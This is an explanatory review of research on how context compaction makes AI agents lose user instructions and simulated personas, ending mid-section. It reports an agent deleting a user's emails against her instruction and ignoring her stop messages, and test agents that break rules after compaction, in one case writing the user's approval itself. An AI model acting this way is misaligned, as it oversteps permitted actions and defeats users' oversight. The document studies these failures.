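In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act through a person's own accounts, had deleted emails against her instructions. Yue had told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and, by her account, triggered a compaction in which the agent lost the instruction. It did not stop when she messaged it from her phone telling it to, and she had to run to the computer to end the process. TechCrunch and other outlets reported the incident from her posts.

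Yue's instruction was a message in the history, like anything a colleague teaches Kessel during a run. If no file or system prompt contained a copy, it could survive only in the summary. OpenClaw now requests summaries in a structured checkpoint format, with guidance on preserving identifiers and an optional focus that the operator sets. Kessel's operators could use that focus to ask the summarizer to keep her beliefs and habits.

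A single incident does not show how often such losses occur, a question that later controlled tests of similar inbox instructions address. The explanation is also Yue's own diagnosis and may be wrong, because a model can disobey an instruction that is still in its context.

The case also doesn't establish that a character would disappear in the same way. Yue gave her instruction once, while Kessel's doubts about small models would come up in many messages, giving the summarizer many chances to record them. But Yue could see her emails disappearing. If Kessel's agent stopped reversing conclusions, its reports would still arrive and might read just as well, so her colleagues could take much longer to notice.

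## Experiments on which instructions survive compaction

In 2026 several groups ran controlled tests of losses like the one Yue reported. They gave an agent explicit instructions, compacted its history and checked whether the summary contained them. The instructions were orders from users, and none described a person. But these are the best measurements so far of what summaries leave out, and some of the instructions that disappear most often resemble the traits that set Dorota Kessel apart.

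### The inbox experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated Yue's situation with a simulated mailbox. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The emails totaled about 157,000 tokens, and the scaffold compacted the history when it reached 100,000, using Pi's summarization prompt. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going" but never authorized a deletion.

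The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases, so these percentages are less precise than they would be with 100 separate summaries.

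Restating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails. The reminder then conflicts with the summary's description of the task, which may be why it only partly worked. Reminding an agent of one of Kessel's beliefs could fail in the same way if the summary described a project she would never have chosen.

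### Instructions planted in long histories

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 instructions, such as using metric units or searching the web before every answer. They added each one to 150 long histories, drawn equally from ordinary chats, tool-using agents and research agents. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the instruction, and a human who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with all of them. On average, 17% of the instructions survived.

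That average covers eight ways of shortening a history, two of which don't involve writing a summary. One of these keeps only the five latest turns, so it had almost no chance of keeping an instruction from the first message. Without those two methods, the average is about 23%. The results also varied greatly with the model, the prompt and the kind of history.

| Summarizer and prompt | Tool-using agents | Research agents | Ordinary chats |
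|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 54% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88% | 98% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-mini did best even though its histories were more than twice as long as the other models'. Pi's prompt has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences, which helped a lot with both kinds of agent history but not with the chats. Each chat history joined well over a hundred separate conversations on average. An agent simulating Kessel on a single project would have a history more like the research agents'.

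In all of these tests, the instruction appeared once, at the beginning. With gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt, 36% of instructions in the tool-using histories survived when they were in the first message, 57% when in the middle and 80% when in the user's last message before compaction. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised the survival rate for the first message to 59% but hardly changed the rate for the last. In histories of only 10,000 tokens, the best survival rates were around 90%.

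The length of the summaries explains part of this. In the tool-using histories, the same model and prompt produced a summary of about 530 tokens from a 10,000-token history and about 630 from a 100,000-token history. The second summary had to cover ten times as much material in nearly the same space. Under the rate–distortion account, it should drop low-weight details first.

Wording made a smaller difference. Labelling the instruction as an important constraint raised its survival from 24% to 38% with Pi's prompt and from 9% to 22% with Anthropic's. Saying that it applied for the rest of the session helped nearly as much, but using both phrases added little. Repeating an instruction in up to ten places quickly improved its survival, and the benefit levelled off at around thirty. Explicitly asking for every lasting instruction to be kept raised survival in the chats from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss-120b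 and from 3% to 38% with Qwen3. Keeping constraints in a separate store outside the summary worked much better than any change of wording.

If a colleague corrected Kessel's agent once, in passing, on the first morning, the correction would therefore have the worst chance of surviving compaction, much worse than that of a belief that came up in thirty messages.

### Rules that disappear while the scores hold

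Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on tasks that can take hours, using OpenCode as the scaffold. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 averaged about 15 compactions per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28. At the highest, GPT-5.4 averaged about two and GPT-5.3-Codex about one.

This made little difference to the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose context windows hold about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro compacted too rarely for its results to be informative.

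None of the alternative methods clearly beat an ordinary summary written by the working model. When a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell as much as it had when old reasoning was removed, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no clear difference. It is therefore worth testing a cheaper summarizer with the model that will read its summaries.

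The scores don't measure whether the agents still knew the rules. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The agent may not copy the original, use the internet or submit work derived from the original. These rules appear only in the first user message, so after compaction the agent has them only if the summary repeats them. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every summary for the three rules. A human who reviewed 110 of them mostly agreed with the model, and when they disagreed, the model had usually overstated what the summary preserved.

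| Compaction | Average number of rules missing, out of three |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

The models omitted rules despite an instruction in OpenCode's summarization prompt to include constraints that should persist. Across all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted all three rules in 80% of its summaries, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

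Because of these differences, the trend in the table may overstate the effect of repeated compaction. Claude Opus 4.6 compacted only about five or six times per run even at low thresholds, so the figures for later compactions probably come mostly from the two GPT models, which lost more rules from the start.

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) avoided this problem by putting the same material through every round. They mentioned 20 project decisions once each in an 88-turn conversation. Every decision departed from the usual choice, for example by allowing seven retries instead of three. Claude's summaries preserved 91% of the decisions after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three. Total compression also rose from 9:1 after the first round to 31:1 after the third, so the losses could come from repeated summarizing, tighter summaries or both.

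This experiment is the closest of these to Kessel's case, because her doubt about small models also departs from the usual choice. Zahn and Chana report that a model that had lost a decision went back to an ordinary default and continued with full confidence. The theory predicts that a simulated person who loses an opinion will likewise go back to a common one and hold it with full confidence.

### What to build and how to work

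Rules written for a benchmark may not be typical of the instructions people give their agents. Salle and colleagues therefore took 44 recorded sessions of people using Claude Code and had a model extract the instructions that still applied when compaction happened. The model found 269, and 81% of them were still in the next summary. The losses depended heavily on the type of instruction.

| Type of instruction | Example | Lost |
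|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Limit on scope | Don't touch a certain file | 36.8% |

The sample contained only 39 process instructions, of which 14 were lost. A judge from another model family found a higher overall loss, 24.5% instead of 19%, and put process instructions slightly above limits on scope. In its results, too, feature requirements were lost least often and the other two types much more often.

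Wang and colleagues used different categories but found a similar result for process instructions, which survived least often with every summarizer when averaged over the three kinds of history. Preferences, which tell the agent how to choose between equally good solutions, often survived best, with a top survival rate of 36%. But their advantage came largely from the research histories, and in the tool-using histories, instructions about what information to withhold survived slightly more often. In some individual comparisons, instructions about permitted actions survived no more often than process instructions.

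Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task. An agent can't build a feature it doesn't know about, but it can continue without the instruction to pause for review, even though it would then be continuing incorrectly. The experiments did not test this hypothesis directly, but it fits the low weight that the theory assigned to character.

### Why the estimates range from 17% to 81%

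The real coding sessions differ from the tests with planted instructions in several ways, and nobody has varied these one at a time. The summarizer is probably one of the most important differences. Most summarizers in Wang and colleagues' experiment were fairly small open models, and GPT-5.4-mini reached 98% in one setting.

The amount of compression matters too. The open models reduced 100,000 tokens to a few hundred, an average ratio of 182 to 1. Zahn and Chana found that 91% of unusual decisions survived a first round of compaction at 9 to 1.

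The instructions also differed. In the coding sessions, over a third were feature requirements, which the summary needed anyway, and users could give an instruction late or repeat it. The planted instructions appeared once, at the start, and often had nothing to do with the surrounding work. For example, a request for metric units looks unimportant in a long history about debugging.

Compaction can still drop natural instructions. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, using histories of agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. Keeping only the five latest turns preserved 17.5%, because agents sometimes repeated a constraint as they worked.

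Kessel's operators would probably use a strong summarizer and allow it several thousand tokens, so the higher estimate is more relevant to them. But the GPT models in ProgramBench were also strong, and their summaries still lost most of the rules.

### How files on disk hide the loss

Salle and colleagues call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal never changes, no user intervenes, and the agent's progress is saved in files it can reread. If the agent forgets a rule that existed only in the conversation, it can't recover that rule by rereading the code.

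*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the part about files. It used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. The researchers stopped the agent a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a task and had one of twelve models summarize the history in about a tenth of its length. The agent then resumed from the same point with the summary. It solved 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5. For comparison, the agent also resumed with no summary, only the original task and whatever was already on disk.

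| Point of compaction | Coding, no summary | Coding, with summary | Web search, no summary | Web search, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.7% | 64.0% | 26.9% | 52.9% |
| 50% | 58.1% | 72.7% | 15.4% | 42.6% |
| 75% | 71.9% | 86.1% | 7.4% | 34.6% |

In coding, the agent solved more than half of the tasks without any record of what it had done, because its edits were still in the repository. In web search, where its findings existed only in the history, it did badly without a summary, and worse the later it was interrupted. This supports the claim that files make a summary's losses harder to notice, because the agent can recover its work from them.

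These tests were much harsher than Salle and colleagues' experiment, which may explain why the overall score dropped instead of staying steady. The coding histories were only a few thousand tokens long, so a tenth of one was a few hundred tokens. The agent was also allowed only as many further actions as the original run had taken. Over 90% of the failures came from running out of actions, so some of those agents might have finished with a higher limit.

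CompAct-Bench doesn't measure the loss of instructions, because the system prompt and the task stayed in place throughout. But Chen and colleagues found that summaries often presented an open hypothesis as a settled conclusion, an error that would matter for a cautious researcher. The error appeared in 56.7% of the runs that failed early and 46.0% of those that ran out of actions. Suppose Kessel suspects that a software bug caused a colleague's experiment to fail and plans to rerun it to check. If a summary recorded the bug as the cause, she would lose both her doubt and her reason for the rerun.

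Much of a simulated researcher's work, including her scripts, data and draft reports, would also be on disk, but most of her reasons for choosing that work would not be. A benchmark that scored only the results would not detect the loss of those reasons.

### Whether a missing instruction changes behaviour

Dropping an instruction from a summary does not always cause harm. Salle and colleagues found that agents in ProgramBench broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases when the summary had dropped it and 0.3% when the summary had kept it. In the real coding sessions, among instructions that became relevant again, agents broke 29% of those the summary had dropped and 19% of those it had kept. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance. Half of the dropped instructions never became relevant, and most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule broke it before any compaction.

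In *Governance Decay*, a separate project from CompAct-Bench, Chen (2026) asked the agent after each compaction to do something that a rule prohibited, such as emailing someone outside the company. Seven models never broke a rule with the full history in view, but did so in 30% of cases after one compaction. To confirm that the missing rule was the cause, Chen edited summaries for one of the models, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary omitted it and never when the same summary included it. Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, so the 30% may be higher than a normal scaffold would produce.

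Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organization, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general norms, such as protecting passwords and keys. The models had already learned the general norms in training, so they needed no reminder. If the same is true of character, an agent would keep the traits that Kessel shares with most careful researchers and lose the ones that make her unusual.

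Behaviour also depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model read it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of cases when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used summaries written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An operator who carefully chose a model to play Kessel could therefore lose much of the benefit by letting whichever model was convenient summarize her history.

An agent may not follow an instruction even when it has the full history. In the tool-using histories, Wang and colleagues asked questions with two possible answers, one of which followed the planted instruction. The model gpt-oss-120b chose that answer 46.1% of the time with no instruction, 65.1% with the instruction at the start of the full history, and 58.5% with a summary that the same model wrote using Anthropic's prompt. The summaries therefore kept (58.5 − 46.1) / (65.1 − 46.1), or 65%, of the instruction's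 effect, although only 19% of them contained the instruction.

Part of that high share may be unrelated to the instruction. A compression method that preserved none of the instructions still scored 50.1%, so shortening the history seems to have changed the answers on its own. A test of Kessel's agent should therefore compare contexts of similar length where possible.

### From a user's orders to an agent's character

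Kessel's habit of reversing conclusions resembles a process instruction, since both concern how to reach an answer. Her preference for rerunning failed experiments resembles a preference in Wang and colleagues' sense. Taken at face value, the experiments suggest that compaction would remove the habit sooner than the preference. Her doubt about small models has no close equivalent in either set of categories, though the unusual project decisions in Zahn and Chana's experiment are fairly similar.

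The comparison is weaker than the matching labels suggest. An agent can mechanically follow all three process instructions that Wang and colleagues tested, which were to search the web before answering, restate the question and end with a one-line summary. Reversing a conclusion takes judgement about which arguments to try it on and what counts as nearly the same support. The preferences they tested, about metric units, preprints and primary sources, affected only the choice between equally acceptable answers. Kessel's priority determines which experiment she does, so it affects the work more and is more likely to appear in a summary as a decision.

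An order is also a written sentence, so a judge can look for it in the summary and a summarizer can copy it. Character usually shows in what the agent does. Kessel may never say that she reverses conclusions, so a summarizer would have to notice the pattern across several arguments and describe it. That is harder than copying a sentence, and the standard prompts don't ask for it. But the pattern would recur, and repetition helped in Wang and colleagues' tests.

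Models also have working habits of their own. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, gave seven models identical tools and instructions for answering questions about data. Some checked the data almost every time. GPT-5.5 answered without looking at it on 54% of the tasks, although its instructions were to compute its answers from the data. Replacing the history with a short memory, rewritten after every step, made agents repeat themselves more but changed average accuracy by at most two points. Since every model had the same instructions, the differences in their behavior must come largely from training, which compaction doesn't affect. If a summary dropped Kessel's habits, the model would still have its own and could revert to them.

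The experiments apply most directly to what people tell the agent about Kessel. A colleague's correction is a user's instruction about how to work, which is one of the kinds of instruction that summaries lost most often in the real coding sessions. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 50 points when a rule was in a user's message, by 45 when it was a memory entry in the history, and not at all when it was in the system prompt, which the scaffold preserved. A correction would have the same protection if the operators copied it into the persona prompt.

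## Predicting a person from a full record and from a summary

To test whether a summary preserves a person, researchers have to give it to a model and compare the model's answers with the person's. Several groups have done this with real people, using both a full record of each person and a shorter version. None compacted an agent's history during a task, but their results are the closest evidence there is on real individuals. Some found that shortening the record caused a much smaller loss than the experiments with instructions would suggest.

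### A two-hour interview and its summary

The clearest comparison is in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and views on current issues. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a questionnaire on five broad personality traits. They answered both again two weeks later, which shows how often people match their own earlier answers.

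For the current version of the study, Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5. They gave the model one kind of description at a time and had it answer 150 survey questions as the person described. They had already removed survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

| What the model had | Survey answers matched | Correlation with real personality scores |
|---|---|---|
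| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% | 0.80 |
| A bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% | 0.82 |
| The full interview | 69.4% | 0.83 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 |

A language model wrote the summaries, keeping the facts and removing each person's way of speaking. With demographics as the generic baseline, the summaries kept 92% ((68.7 − 60.4) / (69.4 − 60.4)) of the full interview's advantage on the survey and 90% on personality. Deleting a random 80% of the transcript still left 74% of the advantage on the survey and 70% on personality. Park and colleagues describe the summary and deletion tests as exploratory. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people.

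The model did much worse with the short paragraphs each participant had written about their background and personality, predicting their survey answers no better than it did from demographics. A short description can therefore lose nearly everything that distinguishes a person, even when she writes it herself. If Dorota Kessel's operators began with one paragraph about her, their persona prompt might help about as little, and nearly all of the agent's resemblance to her would come from its history.

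### Why a fifth of the transcript was nearly enough

A random fifth of the transcript kept almost three quarters of the full transcript's advantage, so the interviews must be highly redundant. If every passage helped with different questions, it would have kept only about a fifth. People return to the same themes, and one fact can support many answers. In an example from Park and colleagues, a participant mentions being enrolled in school, and the model infers that this person probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. They estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give some basis for inferring the answer to another four. They hypothesize that once the model has the relevant information, further details hardly change its predictions.

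We would expect this from the theory of correlated traits, since a few combinations of traits account for much of the variation among people. But redundancy protects themes much better than single remarks. If each passage has a 20% chance of surviving the deletion, so does a remark made only once, but a theme that comes up in ten passages has an 89% chance of surviving in at least one. The average score could therefore stay high even if most single remarks disappeared.

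Kessel's doubt about small models would probably come up often enough for a summary to include it. Her habit of reversing conclusions is more likely to be left out, because she might describe it only once in two hours, or never.

The participants also played five games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.28 with the interview. Predicting the average choice for everyone also gave an error of 0.28, while the participants' own second round differed from their first by 0.21. Since the interview gave the model no advantage, this part of the study can't show any loss from summarizing it. The result is still a warning, because Kessel's work is closer to deciding what to do when something is at stake than to answering a survey.

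### Summaries of survey answers

Other groups have worked from people's answers to long questionnaires, with less consistent results. For *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 people answered 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The researchers held back the answers to 88 questions, which came from 16 experiments on judgement and a shopping study. GPT-4.1-mini then predicted those answers with 71.72% accuracy from the full text of the other answers and 68.02% from a concise summary. Random guessing scored 59.17%, and people's own repeated answers scored 81.72%.

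The summary kept 71% of the full record's advantage over random guessing. This comparison makes both versions look better than they should, because random guessing is much less accurate than guessing what a typical person would say. Toubia and colleagues did not test a description of a typical person, so nobody can calculate from their results how much of the full record's advantage over that baseline the summary kept.

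They also gave the model the summary together with the complete record in a structured format. Accuracy was 67.88%, compared with 70.48% for the structured record alone. Adding the summary seems to have lowered accuracy even though nothing was missing from the context, perhaps because the model relied on the summary's generalizations and paid less attention to the answers. If this happens with agents too, putting Kessel's papers back into the context after a compaction might not fully make up for a poor summary. But the result comes from one model and one kind of summary.

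Peng and colleagues, who ran 19 new studies with people from the same panel, had more success with a different summary. It shortened the record from about 128,000 characters to about 13,000 by replacing answers with statements about them. For example, it gave a person's score and percentile rank on each of five personality traits instead of the 44 answers behind the scores. The simulations performed very similarly with the summary and the full record.

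Percentile ranks may be part of the reason. Given a statement that someone is more anxious than 95% of people, the model doesn't have to work out from her raw answers how unusual she is. This is only a guess, because the models and questions also differed between the two studies. Summarizing also had little accuracy to remove, because the full record was barely more accurate than demographics, though the full record did better on correlation.

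*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) simulated 500 members of a large German household survey and scored the simulations on 183 held-back questions. It gave three open-weight models either the person's past answers as a dialogue or a narrative summary of them. When given all the available information, every model was more accurate with the dialogue, whether or not it reasoned explicitly before answering. Adding more questions to the record helped less after the most informative three quarters had been included. The records were therefore redundant, as in the interview study, but turning them into a narrative still lost something useful.

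### Beliefs, priorities and reasoning in separate profiles

A shorter text can even work better than the record it came from. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write a three-section profile of each of 100 people from the Twin-2K-500 panel. The sections roughly match the three kinds of detail that distinguish Kessel.

- The background section covers who the person is, what they know and what they believe.
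- The decision procedure section describes how they reason under uncertainty.
- The evaluation section covers what they value, including their budget, their attitude to risk and what they were willing to pay for things.

Two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, then predicted the answers to the held-back questions. The profile beat the raw transcript by 1.27 percentage points with nano and 1.19 with mini. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the profile contains no information about the person that the transcript lacks. GPT-4.1-mini had already drawn some of the conclusions, and a small model may use a conclusion more easily than hundreds of answers.

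Ye and colleagues also compared the profile with free-form prose of the same length, written by the same model from the same transcript. The profile was 1.05 points better with nano, but the difference of 0.57 points with mini could have been chance. Neither deleting the section headings nor allowing the writer to make bolder inferences made a reliable difference. The writer's choice of content seems to have mattered more than the formatting.

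Most of the gain came from the evaluation section, which describes the person's priorities. Adding it to the other two sections raised accuracy by 1.44 points with nano and 1.22 with mini. Adding the decision procedure section to the other two changed accuracy by +0.59 and −0.17 points, and neither change was distinguishable from chance. Every version included the background section, so the experiment can't show how much the beliefs in it contributed.

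There are good reasons to doubt that this means a summary of Kessel could leave out her habit of reversing conclusions with little loss of accuracy. A third of the scored items were about whether the person would buy a product at a given price, and the evaluation section contained direct evidence about spending. When Ye and colleagues gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight, the evaluation section no longer produced a reliable overall gain. The section also worsened predictions about the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of money already spent, by 7 points with nano and 11 with mini.

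The descriptions of reasoning were also unlike anything Kessel's colleagues would say about her. GPT-4.1-mini inferred them from general measures, such as how much someone enjoys hard thinking and which errors they make in logic puzzles. The scoring counted only the final choice, so an agent without Kessel's habit would get full marks if it chose the answer she would, even though the habit is part of why her colleagues trust the answer.

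### How an average answer earns a high score

People agree about many things, so a model can score well by predicting what most of them would say. To test how much of the models' accuracy this explains, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, re-analysed four public datasets, including Twin-2K-500 and the studies by Peng and colleagues. They compared the models' predictions with a simple rule that predicts each participant's answer to a question from the average of the other participants' answers. The rule was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points.

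Ahn and colleagues then measured how far each person's answers departed from the average. Suppose a survey asks alignment researchers how likely a finding from a small model is to hold in a large one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer is 55 and Kessel says 10, so her deviation is −45. The part of that deviation that would change if someone asked her again a month later is noise. The stable part may include a general tendency to give low answers, which Ahn and colleagues call the person signal. The rest is specific to her and this question. They call it the person-by-item signal, and it would include Kessel's most distinctive beliefs.

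The Twin-2K-500 participants had answered some questions twice, so Ahn and colleagues could estimate the size of each part and how much of it the model predicted.

| Part of the deviation | Share of the variance | How much the model recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the person and the question | 54.8% | About a tenth |
| The person's general tendency | 6.4% | About a third |
| Noise | 38.8% | None, since it is unpredictable |

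Even with full records, the models missed about nine tenths of the largest part. People's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it, so it was at least partly predictable.

This limits what any comparison between a record and a summary can reveal. If a model uses little of the person-specific detail in the full record, a summary can omit the unused detail without lowering the score. This may also explain why Peng and colleagues' summary did so well. It replaced answers to particular questions with general trait scores, and the model probably made little use of those answers.

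The loss from summarizing appears much larger on a stricter measure, which is how much of the variation in people's deviations the predictions explain. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the model's predictions explained 4.44% of this variation when it had the full record, 2.19% when it had demographics and 0.10% when it had no information about the person. If demographics are treated as a very short summary, they keep 48% of the full record's advantage on this measure, compared with 86% on plain accuracy. Park and colleagues scored their interview summaries on the answers themselves, as Toubia and colleagues did with their survey summaries, so both sets of summaries might look worse on the stricter measure too.

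The records also contained more information than the language models used. A simple statistical method, trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, explained 9.00% of the deviations in the studies by Peng and colleagues and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, while the language models explained 4.44% and 5.28%. A better model might make more use of a full record, and replacing the record with a summary could then reduce accuracy more. An operator who tested a summary of Kessel with one model would need to test it again after switching to a newer one.

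### When a rich record helps

These results seem to conflict with the interview study, in which using the full transcript was about ten points better than always choosing the most common answer. Park and colleagues also compared their simulations with a generic one given no information about the person. Given only demographics, the simulation agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Given both the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. A rich record can therefore move a model's answers well away from generic ones.

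The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the studies differ in how closely the record relates to the questions. The interviews and the General Social Survey both cover family, work, religion and politics, whereas Peng and colleagues used new studies on subjects as varied as hiring algorithms and luxury goods. Ahn and colleagues found the same contrast within Twin-2K-500. The person-specific signal that the model recovered made up 13.4% of the variance in deviations on ten questions about support for government policies, but only 0.4% on 29 other questions, even though people's stable differences were about as large.

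A record of Kessel's views on small models should therefore help an agent answer new questions about small models. It may help much less when the project moves to a subject she has never discussed, which is where her operators would most want her judgement.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found that simulated respondents follow the description of a person much more strictly than the real person does, which could make such failures hard to spot. They call these respondents over-determined. They built 14,000 of them from real participants in the European Social Survey and compared their answers to 15 questions about attitudes with the participants' own. The descriptions explained 19% of the variation in the real answers, but 62% of the variation in answers simulated with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini. Yet the simulated answers had correlations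 of only 0.28 and 0.26, respectively, with those of the people described.

They then removed the three most influential attributes from each description. The descriptions explained about half as much of the variation as before, and the models relied more on a few of the remaining attributes. When the researchers removed only the most influential attribute, the second most influential took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. If a summary dropped Kessel's pessimism about small models but kept the fact that she studies deceptive models, the agent might base its answers on that fact instead. Its answers could remain just as consistent, so consistency would be poor evidence that the agent still resembled her.

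### Interviews and real dilemmas

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) asked people what they would do, whereas survey questions are mostly about what people think. An AI interviewer asked each of 46 adults ten open questions about matters such as their fears, values and relationships, followed by a few questions about their answers. The participants then responded to 25 dilemmas in which they had to trade one value or obligation against another, and GPT-5 tried to predict their responses.

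| What the model had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full interview | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| No model, only the other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |

To find out why the full interview didn't help, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 453 of GPT-5's wrong predictions. In 85% of them, Claude found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives, so here too the summary had no useful evidence to leave out. GPT-5 overlooked relevant evidence in about 4% and failed to combine evidence from different answers in another 4%. In the remaining 7%, it drew the wrong conclusion from a relevant passage, typically by predicting that people would follow rules, keep the peace and honour every obligation when they had been more pragmatic.

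Claude also read the transcripts without seeing anyone's answers. It found some relevant evidence for 52% of the 782 person-question pairs, but only 9 pairs had an explicit statement about the kind of situation in the dilemma. When there was evidence, the option it favoured matched the person's choice 35% of the time, while guessing the most common answer was right 48% of the time for the same cases.

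The interviews did contain information about personality. Adding the follow-up questions raised the model's accuracy in guessing people's self-reported personality type from 33% to 54%, with two guesses allowed, but hardly changed its predictions about dilemmas. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits but not how they make decisions. After a compaction, an agent simulating Kessel could therefore match her on a personality test and still be no better than a stranger at choosing the experiment she would run next.

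The dilemmas may partly explain the negative result. Five pairs of questions presented the same trade-off in two ways, and participants took the same position on both only a third of the time. Unlike Park and colleagues' study, this one had no retest, so it is unclear how much of anyone's answers a perfect record could have predicted. With 46 participants, the study also can't rule out an improvement of up to about three points. Kessel's research decisions may well be more consistent than an ordinary person's answers to unfamiliar dilemmas, since her colleagues can already name some of her patterns.

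### What changes when the record is a work history

The interview study shows that a summary can be much shorter than its source and still contain most of what a model can use to predict someone's attitudes. Length alone is therefore unlikely to make a coding agent's summary lose the information needed to simulate Kessel. The summary's purpose is a more plausible cause, because the summaries in these experiments described people, while a scaffold's summary is meant to record whatever the agent needs to continue its work.

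A summary's purpose also determines how much space the person gets. Almost everything in Park and colleagues' transcripts is about the participant, so her outlook didn't have to share space with a list of completed runs. Peng and colleagues gave a person 13,000 characters, but the summary in Anthropic's worked example of compaction is mostly about the task. A few general sentences about Kessel might fit, but the participants' own paragraphs in the interview study show how little such sentences can add.

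None of these experiments tested a summary of a summary, either. Zahn and Chana's project decisions also survived the first round of summarization well, but fewer than half were left after the third. The interview summaries might have declined at a different rate, but a good result after one round is weak evidence of what happens in an agent that compacts fifteen times.

The interview summary's 92% is also an average over more than a thousand people, so the loss could be much larger for someone whose judgement is as unusual as Kessel's.

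The history of a long run may also be more valuable than an interview because it records choices made in particular situations, such as which result to set aside and which experiment to rerun. The interviews about dilemmas contained almost no explicit evidence of that kind. Many of the choices would be the simulation's own and might differ from what the real Kessel would do, but a colleague's corrections would add evidence from outside the model. If a summary reduced all of this to a description of her as sceptical and careful, the next agent would have to guess at her decisions again.

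## What rewriting by a model does to voice and explicit reasoning, once and repeatedly

When a model summarized Park and colleagues' interviews, it removed each person's way of speaking, but the summaries still predicted attitudes almost as well as the transcripts. A simulated Dorota Kessel might therefore keep her opinions even if she lost her voice. But her wording also contains her reasons, and models tend to change both the wording and the reasons when they rewrite people's prose.

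### One rewrite by three models

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) measures the effect of a single rewrite on 300 personal stories, which averaged 244 words and came from sources such as Reddit posts, written recollections and transcribed oral histories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. One prompt was to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another was only to rewrite it, and the third was to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

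Van Nuenen compared the originals and rewrites on 13 markers of style, such as the variety of the vocabulary and the frequency of contractions. An invented example shows what some of them measure. Suppose the agent playing Kessel had written this in its notes:

> I wasn't happy with the argument, so I tried arguing the opposite from the same premises. That worked too, because none of them involved model size, so I dropped the argument.

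A rewrite that moved in the direction van Nuenen found, but much further than usual, might read:

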